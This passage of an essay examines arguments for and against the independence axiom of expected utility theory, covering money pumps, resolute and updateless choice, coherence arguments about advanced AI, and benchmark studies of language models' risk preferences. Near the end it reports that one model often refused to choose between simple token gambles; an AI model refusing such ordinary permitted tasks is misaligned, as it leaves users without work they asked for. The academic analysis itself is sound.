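An agent can also reject indifference to stages and value a lottery by working back from its last stage. If the draw has two stages, she first replaces the 10/11 chance of 5 million with its value, 1.653. She then values B at 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008. This is more than the value of A, so she prefers B from the start, and her preferences before and after the announcement agree.

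But if the dealer reads out the ticket number all at once, she values B at 0.990. She would therefore pay up to 0.018 to hear the number in two steps, although every ticket pays the same either way. Unless she cares about the timing itself, that payment is already a sure loss. Buchak cannot avoid this conclusion by appealing to timing, because her theory applies the risk function only to the chances of final outcomes.

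### Regret that one can see coming

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, presents the argument in terms of predictably regrettable consequences, which result from mistakes that the agent could have recognised beforehand. This definition excludes bad luck and the painful feelings that regret theory adds to outcomes. Preferences are "prerational" if some way of behaving avoids such consequences in every finite decision tree. Hammond proves that prerational preferences must be complete and transitive and satisfy independence, and concludes that Allais's preferences are irrational.

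He illustrates the idea with an example Savage used to explain why his own answers to Allais had been a mistake. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

This is convincing because the man himself accepts that the second way of looking at the radio is right. The agent who holds A may not think the same about the swap. She wants the sure million before the announcement and the chance of 5 million after it, and the theorem doesn't show which of these preferences is the mistake. If she thinks both are reasonable responses to different situations, she has no mistake to regret.

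Hammond also requires the consequences to include anything relevant to the decision, including regret and sunk costs. This makes consequentialism more plausible but the assumption of an unrestricted domain less plausible, because the domain then includes decision trees as nonsensical as some of the options that Savage's theory requires people to rank.

### Gustafsson's pump and what it assumes

The pump that starts with A is an example of Gustafsson's general money pump for independence. It works against anyone who prefers X to Y but also prefers a p chance of Y, otherwise Z, to the same chance of X, otherwise Z. She starts with the lottery that contains Y. The dealer offers to go away for a small payment, and if she refuses and the event with probability p occurs, he offers her X in place of Y. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected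 Utility Theory*, presents an earlier version and credits Hammond with a similar tree. The argument assumes that:

- separability holds;
- the agent uses backward induction;
- if she prefers one lottery to another, she would still prefer it at some small price;
- it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free;
- the situation is possible;
- preferences that would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation are irrational everywhere.

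Indifference to stages isn't on the list because Gustafsson builds it into his definitions. He treats a prospect as just a set of final outcomes and their probabilities.

Critics of backward induction object that it requires an agent to trust her own future rationality even after she has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson designs his pump to avoid this objection. In his pump, backward induction recommends paying the dealer, which ends the dealings at once. To show that she should pay, he has to assume only that she stays rational as long as she hasn't yet done anything irrational.

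The pump doesn't work on someone who chooses A and D but is indifferent between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million, because she has no preference between X and Y for the dealer to exploit. To cover this case, Gustafsson adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. We can illustrate the adapted argument with our agent's numbers.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether she holds B or C. If she gets B, the dealer offers to swap it for A for a fee of 0.006. If she gets C, he offers to swap it for D for the same fee. She accepts either offer, because A is worth 0.0099 more to her than B, and D is worth 0.0079 more than C. But an even chance of A or D gives her the same odds as an even chance of B or C, namely a 50 percent chance of a million, a 5 percent chance of 5 million and a 45 percent chance of nothing. She therefore pays 0.006 without changing her odds. If she foresees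 this, she will pay 0.003 before the toss to avoid both offers.

This pump also assumes that it is better to have the same chances of slightly better outcomes. Buchak accepts this assumption, since her theory respects stochastic dominance. To defend Allais's choices, she therefore has to challenge one of the other assumptions.

The full independence axiom also forbids a preference from becoming a tie when both options are mixed with the same third option, and neither pump rules this out by itself. Gustafsson gives an artificial example with good, neutral and "cancelling" outcomes. A lottery is worth its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is then better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed with an even chance of a cancelling outcome, both lotteries are worth zero.

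To deal with such ties, Gustafsson makes the good outcome very slightly worse, though still better than the neutral one. A stronger dominance principle then implies that the lottery containing it is worse than before, and so worse than the other lottery. This turns the tie into a reversal, which the dealer can exploit. The step also assumes completeness and transitivity, so the case against every violation of independence is weaker than the case against reversals.

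### What a sure loss proves

Few dealers know our preferences exactly and offer to go away for a fee. The loss is also small, since our agent would never pay more than 0.0099 to have the swap removed. The threat itself is strange, because the dealer would lose money on average by carrying it out. He would be giving her a gamble that pays about $4.5 million on average in exchange for $1 million.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz uses a related case, cyclical preferences, to question whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. He constructs a money pump that foresight can't stop, but it works only because the exploiter persists with his offers.

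Gustafsson replies that it doesn't matter how likely any of this is. He isn't claiming that violating independence is costly in practice. Whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet, so one possible case is enough. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the preferences are rational. It gives much less help to someone deciding whether to change them, because the occasional fee may be a small price for the caution she wants. (How often an AI system would meet such traders is a separate question.)

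Thoma's deeper objection is that we usually call someone irrational in this sense because she fails to achieve her own ends, so the charge depends on what those ends are. If an agent cares about lotteries for their own sake, as someone who values security in itself might, then at each point she gets the lottery she most wants at that point, and it is hard to say that she has failed. On this view even dominance is open to doubt, because someone who values security enough might take a safe option that turns out worse in every state.

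Suppose instead that she cares only about outcomes and treats lotteries just as means to them. Then paying for nothing is clearly a failure. But Thoma agrees with Buchak that caring about outcomes doesn't settle how much risk to take to get them. Thoma argues that the agent can therefore reasonably turn down the swap, even though she happens to prefer it, and so never need to pay the dealer. Satisfying independence is therefore not the only good way to avoid the loss.

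The weak point is the idea that an agent can reasonably act against her own preference between lotteries. If that preference reflects everything she cares about, it is unclear what could justify choosing the other option, and Gustafsson thinks nothing could. Thoma can answer that this objection assumes the agent's preferences between lotteries are ends in themselves, and that on this assumption the sure loss no longer shows that the agent has failed.

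Our agent can't avoid the difficulty by refusing to deal. If she refuses to pay the dealer but accepts the swap later, she ends up with B, though she would rather have paid and kept A. If she also refuses the swap, she keeps the whole million, but she has to turn down something she prefers at the time. To justify that, she needs a reason to care, after a number above 89 has come up, that tickets 1 to 89 would have paid her a million.

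## Is it rational to act on worlds that did not come about?

A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. Benjamin gets her to put this preference in writing before the toss, which he loses. As she is about to give Abigail the treat, he shows her the signed statement and asks for another toss, arguing that she still prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, telling him that he had his chance.

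Machina (1989) tells this story in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* to defend people who violate independence. The mother wanted the children to have even chances of getting the treat, and by that standard she is right to refuse a second toss. If she tossed again every time Benjamin lost the first toss, Abigail's overall chance would be one in four. Benjamin's demand makes sense only if she ignores the first toss, as separability requires. Machina thinks the mother has no reason to ignore it. A risk that someone has borne is over, but having borne it can affect what they want next, just as someone who had pasta for lunch may not want it again for dinner.

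This suggests a rule for choosing partway through a gamble. The agent puts back the branches that didn't happen, with their original probabilities, and ranks the resulting lotteries by the same formula as before.

The agent from the money pump has the risk function p² and holds a sure million. The dealer announces that the ticket number is above 89 and offers to swap her million for a 10/11 chance of 5 million. Suppose she still counts what tickets 1 to 89 would have paid. If they would have paid a million, keeping her million gives her A, worth 1, and swapping gives her B, worth 0.9901, so she keeps it. If they would have paid nothing, keeping it gives her C, worth 0.0121, and swapping gives her D, worth 0.02, so she swaps. She makes both of Allais's choices and sticks to them, so the dealer cannot exploit her.

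The rule works with any formula, however odd, that gives every lottery a value, so carrying out plans this way is no evidence that an agent's preferences are reasonable. The rule also makes her depend on her memory. If she forgets what the first 89 tickets would have paid, she can't tell whether she wants the swap, even though she knows exactly what she can still get.

### Why the other tickets might matter

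The mother has a good reason to remember the first toss, because it gave Benjamin a fair chance. But a defender of independence can count that chance as part of the result, as with Diamond's coin toss.

The strength of the mother's preference may also matter. In a 2010 LessWrong post, Academian defends independence by treating a preference as something for which a person would give up a little probability of what matters to her. If the mother wouldn't accept even a tiny extra risk that neither child gets the treat in order to toss the coin, she is indifferent in the axiom's sense, and her liking for the toss only breaks ties. Ihor Kendiukhov replies in his 2026 essay *On The Independence Axiom* that this defence works only for faint preferences, and that people's attitudes to large risks aren't faint.

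It is harder to see why the other tickets should matter to someone who has treated nobody unfairly and just wants to be rich. Kendiukhov suggests they can act as a safety net. Suppose you have a 90 percent chance of getting $1 million. You must choose in advance what you get otherwise, either $5,000 or a coin toss that doubles or halves your wealth. Kendiukhov thinks you can afford to choose the coin toss, but that you might prefer the $5,000 if you had a 90 percent chance of getting nothing instead of $1 million.

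One commenter on the essay pointed out that the million doesn't protect you against the loss. The coin toss brings a 5 percent risk of halving your wealth in both cases, and if that happens, you haven't won the million. Another noticed that the argument implies the opposite of what people choose in Allais's problem, where they play safe when the other tickets pay a million and gamble when they pay nothing.

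### Sticking to the plan

McClennen defends resolute choice by pointing to how badly the alternatives turn out, so his argument doesn't need the other tickets to matter in themselves. In the last section, the sophisticated chooser paid the dealer 0.005 to withhold an offer, while a resolute chooser with the same preferences kept the whole million. An agent who cares about results therefore seems to have a reason to be resolute. On this view, a person's earlier and later selves should cooperate, like members of a team, when guarding against one another would leave them all worse off.

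A commenter on Kendiukhov's essay makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can read his intentions will rescue him only if he is going to pay $100 when they reach town. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. If he considers only what is still possible, he won't pay, so the driver leaves him behind. If he could turn himself into someone who keeps to such plans, he would do it at once for purely forward-looking reasons.

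This shows that an agent benefits from being resolute, but not that handing over the $100 is rational when the time comes. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he suggests that the rationality of an action is local. If so, an action must make sense when the agent performs it, and belonging to a good plan is not enough.

Gustafsson develops this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* by asking what the resolute agent wants when the ticket number turns out to be above 89. If she wants the swap but declines it, she acts against her own preference, and Gustafsson thinks nothing could justify that.

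McClennen's supporters can answer that keeping the million still serves her ends. It is worth 1, and she would have had only 0.995 if she hadn't been able to trust herself. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to make the plan but not to follow it now. After the announcement, the alternative is the swap, which she values at 1.65.

The other possibility is that adopting the plan changed what she wants, so that she now prefers to keep the million. Keeping it is then not irrational, but she avoids being exploited by the dealer only by giving up the preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. Gustafsson calls this "a victory for money-pump arguments". The original problem also didn't include the option of changing her preferences. Even if she has it, it may have drawbacks serious enough that she won't take it.

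Gustafsson doubts that anyone has a reason to care about keeping to her plans for its own sake. An agent who did care would prefer "a million, as planned" to "the gamble, after breaking the plan". But whatever made the plan attractive is in the past, and having once decided on it gives her no reason to go on. A specific wish not to be the victim of a money pump would not help either, because the loss may already be a sunk cost by the time she could act on that wish.

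### Preferences over whole plans

The philosopher Elliott Thornley put Gustafsson's dilemma to Kendiukhov in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*. Kendiukhov replied that the dilemma assumes the wrong kind of preference. The agent he has in mind, who ranks strategies by long-run growth, has only ever had preferences between whole plans. She prefers the plan to keep the million both before and after the announcement, so she neither acts against her preference nor changes it.

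Another commenter asked in what sense such an agent prefers the gamble to the million, given that she never chooses it. She would choose it if the two were her only options and there had never been any other tickets. She has one preference for that situation and another for the situation with the tickets, and they don't conflict. Machina gives the same answer, and it escapes the dilemma.

It doesn't give her a reason for having these preferences. One critic on LessWrong argued that anyone who gives up separability turns down something that would satisfy her better in her present circumstances. Since money pumps are bad for the same reason, the critic found it odd to worry about them and then give up separability.

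An agent who pays the dealer is worse off whichever ticket comes up, whereas one who refuses the swap is worse off on tickets 90 to 99 but better off on ticket 100, and before the draw she thought the whole plan was worth it. So a resolute agent can be coherent and avoid sure losses. But unless she cares about something like fairness, she lacks a convincing explanation of why the tickets that didn't come up should still count.

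### Updateless decision theory

A group of writers on LessWrong came to the same issue from a different question. Wei Dai was trying to work out how a program should choose if there may be several copies of it. Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) describes a game in which someone copies you in your sleep. You and the copy wake up in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives the person who presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

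Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and it is equally likely to be A or B. You and the copy are in identical situations, so you will press the same button. If that button is A or B, the chance that somebody is protected is one half. If it is C, somebody is certain to be protected. But you don't know which of you is the original, so for you C is an even chance of vaccine A or vaccine B. You therefore prefer a lottery to each of its possible results, which independence forbids.

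Dai's explanation is that independence makes sense when the probabilities concern which possible world is actual. Only one is, so we can arguably ignore what would have happened in the others. But the original and the copy both exist, and how useful vaccine A is to one depends on what the other gets. The violation disappears if each outcome describes what happens to both the original and the copy. Button C then leads for certain to "one of each", and the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice. So the example counts against scoring each copy's result separately, but a planner who scores whole worlds can still maximise expected utility.

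In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov argued that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents will exist. Whichever one exists can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other would have valued. Each agent expects 0.5 units if both would serve themselves, but 1.5 if both would serve the other. They can never meet, so the trade depends on each being able to predict what the other would do. Dai wondered whether all sufficiently intelligent agents, in all possible worlds, should then adopt one set of compromise preferences, and noted that these might not fit expected utility theory.

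Two months after the post on copies, Dai wrote up updateless decision theory. An updateless agent considers complete policies, which specify an action for every observation it might make. It picks the policy that is best according to its starting beliefs and follows it after each observation, without recalculating as if the other observations had been impossible. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, it doesn't need to have made a plan in advance. It can work out which policy it would have chosen when a problem arises. This avoids Gustafsson's objection that a past decision gives no reason to act, because the agent's reason is the quality of the policy.

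### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example is the counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega asks for the money, and you will never meet Omega again.

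| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates on the coin compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay, while an updateless agent compares an expected gain of $4,950 with nothing and pays. One participant in the 2009 discussion said that you should keep the money because the game is over, and nothing you do now can bring you anything on heads. Another treated the disagreement as two programming tasks. If the program is written after the toss, paying can only lose $100. If it is written before the toss, a program that pays has an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. Both calculations are correct, and the participant saw no reason why a single program had to be best for both tasks.

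A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which came up again in the comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Whichever way it lands, people who pay end up with $9,900 and people who refuse get nothing, so the updateless policy is better in every world, including the actual one.

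But neither example violates independence. Both may seem to, since you prefer keeping $100 to losing it but choose a policy that loses it on tails. Independence would forbid this if the two policies gave the same result on heads, but Omega's prediction makes that result depend on what you would do on tails. The updateless agent in the table maximises expected utility by choosing among whole policies.

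Without a predictor, an expected utility maximiser usually makes the same choices whether or not it updates. The branches that didn't happen add the same amount to the value of every option, so leaving them out changes nothing. For an agent with the risk function p², they can change the ranking. The two features are therefore separate, and the agents below show how they combine. (All four value each dollar equally when they deal with Omega. With the million, they have the same utilities as before.)

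| Agent | Omega asks for $100 after tails | The dealer offers the swap after a number above 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, updates | Refuses | Swaps |
| Expected utility, updateless | Pays | Swaps |
| Risk function p², updates | Refuses | Swaps |
| Risk function p², updateless | Pays | Keeps the million |

An agent pays Omega because it is updateless. To keep the million, it must also violate independence. Kendiukhov's essay presents research on updateless agents as converging on the rejection of independence, but several readers doubted this, and one pointed out that an updateless agent can satisfy the axiom when it chooses its policy. In a later comment, Kendiukhov said that how to rank probability distributions and which distribution each action leads to are orthogonal questions.

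### Garrabrant's argument

A better argument from updatelessness leads to a weaker conclusion. Kendiukhov's essay quotes a December 2022 comment by Garrabrant. Every argument for utility that Garrabrant knows of assumes or implies that after an observation, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". If agents don't have to stop caring about those worlds, the arguments fail. Garrabrant concludes only that nobody has shown that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, not that it can't.

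The claim fits the arguments in the last section, since Hammond's derivation and Gustafsson's money pumps both assume separability. An updateless agent doesn't accept separability, and neither does Garrabrant's couple if they settle for Atlanta after the California job falls through.

Arguments from consistency also apply only when an agent makes more than one decision. Nesov described the agent in 2009 as making a single global decision, with its particular actions as parts. Such an agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence, and choose the policy whose lottery ranks highest.

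Garrabrant's argument against the independence axiom doesn't have to rely on expected utility, because there is a case for updatelessness that doesn't presuppose the axiom. The usual reason for paying Omega is that the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing. But an agent with the risk function p² also pays, because it values the policy at $2,425. And in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, anyone who respects dominance will pay.

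One difficulty with the theory, though, is that an agent that never updates has to keep judging policies by its initial beliefs, which someone has to specify. The planner who wanted to give everyone fair chances faced the same problem of an arbitrary starting point. Uncertainty about mathematics is even harder to handle, because a calculation, unlike a coin toss, can't come out differently in another possible world. Dai originally used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty and called this a temporary placeholder. In the comments on Kendiukhov's essay, he wrote that the problem was still open, as far as he knew.

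### An ideal planner

In *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), Benja Fallenstein argues that even an agent that chooses among whole plans should satisfy independence. Fallenstein imagines that you own a genie, an AI powerful enough to consider every possible lookup table, where each table lists what to do in every conceivable situation. You write down a formula that ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and the genie uses it to pick the best table. An outcome contains everything about the world that matters to you, and nothing else. If you care whether a parent tosses a coin to decide which child gets a car, the toss belongs in the outcome.

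Fallenstein then compares independence with a rule about evidence. If you know that you will be more confident of something tomorrow whatever the news is, you should be more confident already. Likewise, if one result of an experiment would make a course of action look better than it does now, and the other result would make it look no worse, it should look better already.

The agent with the risk function p² breaks this rule. Before the draw, she values B at 0.9901. If she hears that the number is 89 or below, B becomes a sure million, which she values at 1. If she hears that it is above 89, B becomes a 10/11 chance of 5 million, which she values at 1.65. She therefore knows that, whatever she hears, she will value B more than she does now and at least as much as A, yet she chooses A.

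This is probably the clearest way to see what is strange about her preferences, but it works only if she revalues B after the announcement. An updateless agent with the same formula still counts all hundred tickets, so it values B at 0.9901 both before and after the announcement, whatever the number. Since no announcement makes B look better, the agent does not violate the rule. Fallenstein's comparison is therefore another argument of the kind that Garrabrant described.

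Kendiukhov instead accepts that independence is nearly trivial for the genie, but objects that the genie stands outside time, while real agents make one decision after another. A commenter answered that updateless agents step outside time in the same way, and that a resolute plan is the kind of thing the genie chooses. That seems right, and it makes Kendiukhov's concession unnecessary, since the genie will apply any formula you give it and Buchak's is as easy to write down as a sum.

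So Fallenstein's best remaining argument rests on how outcomes are described. If they include everything that matters to you, it is natural to ask what the rest of the lottery could add. Buchak answers that you still have to decide how much weight to give the worse possibilities. That answer applies to the genie's one choice among tables as much as to a person's choice between A and B, because neither choice depends on what the agent does after an observation.

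## Will advanced AI systems come to satisfy the axiom?

Training and competition might produce AI systems that satisfy independence, whether or not rationality requires it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this prediction in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in later essays, including *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). According to this argument, if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, some series of trades will leave it with a guaranteed loss. Developers try to make AI systems capable, and a capable system won't keep throwing away things it values, so highly capable systems will end up behaving as if they maximised expected utility.

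In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report that AI safety researchers knew people often violate expected utility theory but traditionally assumed that advanced AI wouldn't, so they wanted solutions compatible with the theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption, and one of their alternatives is to build tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit any overall utility function.

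People who predict that advanced AI systems will satisfy independence often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. Thornley collects examples of this claim in *There are no coherence theorems* and denies that such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, establishes what follows from the axioms, but not that violating them leads to losses. Money pump arguments do link violations to losses, but the ones for independence also assume separability, so they don't support the prediction for resolute or updateless agents.

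### What exploitation costs

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, accepts that there is a money pump for independence, though not for every axiom. An agent that violates continuity, for example, may pay a penny to avoid any risk of some disaster, however tiny, but this isn't a sure loss because the penny buys a little safety. Bales mainly doubts the further assumption that capable systems will get rid of every preference that someone could exploit.

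Competition may not lead agents to satisfy the axioms. Companies compete fiercely, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. With three directors and three options, one majority can prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X. Boards still vote this way, presumably because the cycles do little harm or voting has other advantages. Greater intelligence may not lead agents to satisfy the axioms either. Some psychologists observe that many animals come closer to satisfying them than people do, and Bales suggests that an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

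Immunity to money pumps is useful only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the necessary offers. An exploiter also has other methods, such as fraud, threats or knowing more about the market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect the agent against these.

Becoming immune also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as better financial reasoning. Calculating expected utilities exactly is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in much detail, though it may be able to approximate them. And an AI that designs its own successor may not want the successor to have different preferences. Bales illustrates this with cyclic preferences, but it also applies to the agent with the risk function p². If she builds a successor that maximises the expectation of her own utilities, it will choose Allais's gamble B over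 the sure million, which she thinks is the wrong choice.

Bales concludes that complete immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what an agent must give up for it, but that the threat of exploitation may push AI systems some way towards expected utility, mostly in situations they often encounter. Grace (2021) also argues that there is pressure in one direction, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

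That pressure looks weak for independence in most settings, because only a dealer who knew the agent's risk function could run the earlier money pump, and only for a tiny fee. AI systems are easier targets than people in one respect, because anyone with access to one copy can question it thousands of times, work out its preferences and then trade with all the other copies. An AI used for trading might well lose its exploitable preferences under that pressure, but one that writes software would rarely encounter such offers.

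### Many small gambles

Facing many gambles may push agents towards maximising expected utility even if nobody tries to exploit them. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Stuart Armstrong proved that an agent that violates independence will still choose almost as if only the gambles' averages mattered, provided it faces enough of them.

Armstrong replaces independence with two conditions. The agent values a lottery at almost its mean if the spread is small enough compared with the mean, and it never values a lottery at more than its mean. Suppose the agent can accept or refuse n independent gambles, each with a mean of at least β and a standard deviation below K, both measured in utility.

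1. If it accepts them all, the total has a mean of at least nβ.
2. The standard deviation of the total is less than K√n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.
3. The spread divided by the mean is therefore less than K/(β√n), which gets as small as we like when n is large enough. Accepting everything is then worth almost the full mean.
4. If the agent refused a sizeable share of the gambles, the mean of the rest would be clearly lower, and the rest can't be worth more than their mean. So it must accept nearly all of them, by value.

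Suppose an agent has the risk function p² and values every dollar equally. Someone offers her an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, once or many times.

| Number of bets | Average total gain | Value of the package to her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about $491,500 |

She refuses one bet or two, accepts three, and values ten thousand at more than 98 percent of their average.

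The table treats each row as a single package. Suppose instead that she can take up to a hundred bets one at a time, learns each result before the next bet, and considers only what is still possible. She will refuse the hundredth bet whatever happened before, because a single bet is worth −$25 to her. Knowing this, she treats the ninety-ninth as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. Repetition therefore changes her choices only if she keeps to a plan for the whole series or doesn't learn the results until the end.

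The gambles also have to be independent of each other. Thousands of copies of one AI system may make thousands of decisions a minute, but if they share a flaw, they can all go wrong at once, with no good outcomes to offset the bad ones. Rare disasters cause a different problem, because they can make a gamble's standard deviation very large relative to its mean. If each gamble's standard deviation is a thousand times its mean, our agent will reject any package of fewer than roughly 320,000 gambles.

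Armstrong's result also takes the utility function as given, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived one from the agent's choices. The result doesn't make any agent satisfy the axiom, either. Our agent still ranks packages by her risk function, and she can pick A and D if someone offers her Allais's choices just once.

### When gains compound

In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov objects that gains and losses add up in Armstrong's gambles but multiply in investments. Suppose a bettor can stake any share of her wealth at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If she stakes everything on heads each time, her average wealth after 100 tosses is about 83 million times what she started with. But she ends up with nothing unless all 100 tosses land heads, so that one case accounts for the entire average.

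Kelly betting avoids this. The bettor stakes the share f that maximises the expected growth in the logarithm of her wealth, which is

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

The best share is 20 percent. If the coin lands heads 60 times in 100, she ends up with about 7.5 times her starting wealth.

Kelly betting satisfies independence, so compounding alone doesn't create a conflict with the axiom. If the agent's utility is the logarithm of wealth, compounding doesn't undermine Armstrong's theorem either, because gains that multiply wealth add to its logarithm. Kendiukhov's objection applies only if utility is measured in money.

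Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with Ole Peters, goes further than Kelly. It holds that an agent should maximise the rate at which its wealth grows over time. The formula for this rate depends on how wealth changes, using the logarithm of wealth if gains multiply and wealth itself if they add. Kendiukhov argues that such an agent violates independence because its attitude to risk depends on its surroundings.

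One commenter replied that the surroundings change only the agent's policy. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will be almost risk-neutral about small bets whose payoffs are added to her wealth, because winning x when she has W raises the logarithm by about x/W. Kendiukhov answered that ergodicity economics requires exact neutrality about such bets. The two rules disagree about large bets. With $100, someone who maximises average wealth accepts an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $50, but someone who maximises the expected logarithm refuses, because she values the bet the same as having $89 for certain. The commenter thought refusing was also better for long-run growth, since large losses risk ruin.

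Kendiukhov also describes a genuine violation. Suppose two gambles share a component C, and the agent picks its formula by looking at the whole process. If C multiplies wealth, the agent evaluates the whole gamble using the logarithm of wealth, and if C adds to wealth, it uses wealth itself. Its choice between the other components can then depend on C, which the axiom forbids. But this follows from an extra rule about mixed processes, and Kendiukhov doesn't explain why the risk an agent takes on the branch that happened should depend on how wealth would have grown on a branch that didn't. Another commenter thought the theory violates completeness instead, because no single formula suits both a gamble that adds to wealth and one that multiplies it. Kendiukhov answered by applying a different formula to each.

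The essay also uses growth rates to defend Ellsberg's choices, but the argument contains a mathematical error. It claims that the growth rate from staking a fixed share f of wealth is a concave function of the probability p of winning, so not knowing p lowers average growth. The essay's formula, p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is linear in p, so uncertainty about p does not change average growth.

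### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to test how existing AI systems choose between gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of options from a set of 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked them to choose one from each pair. They then fitted a utility to each event, assuming that the more reliably a model picks one event over another, the further apart the two events' utilities are.

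They did the same for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility. The gap between the two was smaller for models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. This was also true when the lottery's description gave no probabilities, with a correlation of −0.68 between the test score and the gap. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

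This is evidence against a strong risk function. On the utility scale, an agent with the risk function p² places a 50% chance of $100 a quarter of the way from nothing to $100, while an expected utility maximiser places it halfway. The researchers could detect this difference because they measured the utilities of events without using gambles. But their method depends on reliability being a good measure of strength of preference. A small average gap could also hide the Allais pattern, which in our agent comes from a difference of only 0.0099 between A and B.

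Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested independence directly in *Sparks of Rationality*. They asked models to choose between two lotteries, then mixed both with a third lottery and counted how often the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

But the prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain, and the example in the paper is very easy. The first choice is between $30 and $20. In the second, each option has a 67 percent chance of paying the same amount as before and otherwise pays $10. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance picks the $30 option both times, including our agent with the risk function p². A model that doesn't has probably misread the question. So the result shows that reasoning reduces mistakes, but not whether the models' preferences satisfy the axiom,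 because a model that passes this test could still violate independence when neither option dominates.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that are just as good to a model as a gamble. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and answered each question 50 times. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, but the study counts a score of about 9.5 as risk-neutral. The sure amounts went up in whole tokens, so a model that chooses the gamble over 9 tokens and a sure 10 over the gamble scores about 9.5.

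The researchers think newer models calculate a gamble's expected value. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. The hypothesis would also explain why newer models' answers vary less with the wording of the question, since the calculation stays the same. If the hypothesis is right, the models moved towards expected value because they became better at arithmetic and more inclined to use it, not because of exploitation.

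Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious than the other leading models, and its answers depended more on the setting. It was also less stable across repeated runs, although the paper calls it "substantially more stable". Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for the others. The researchers also report that its successor, Opus 5.5, was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Caution therefore doesn't have to disappear as models improve.

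### Why an even chance can't test independence

Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they used only even odds. That is enough to measure caution but not to test the axiom. GPT-4.1's answer of 7.57 fits an expected utility maximiser that satisfies independence and for which x tokens have utility x^0.71. It fits equally well an agent that violates independence, for which every token is worth the same and r(0.5) is 0.38. We would have to vary the probabilities to tell the two apart.

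Even perfect neutrality proves little. Suppose an agent has the risk function p², and x tokens have utility x². It values an even chance of 20 tokens at 0.25 × 400 = 100, which is exactly the utility of 10 tokens. But it makes Allais's choices if we offer them in tokens:

| Option | Average payout | Value to this agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 tokens for certain | 10 | 100 |
| B: 89% chance of 10, 10% chance of 15 | 10.4 | 99.26 |
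| C: 11% chance of 10 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| D: 10% chance of 15 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A model that maximises the average payout picks B and D, while this agent picks A and D.

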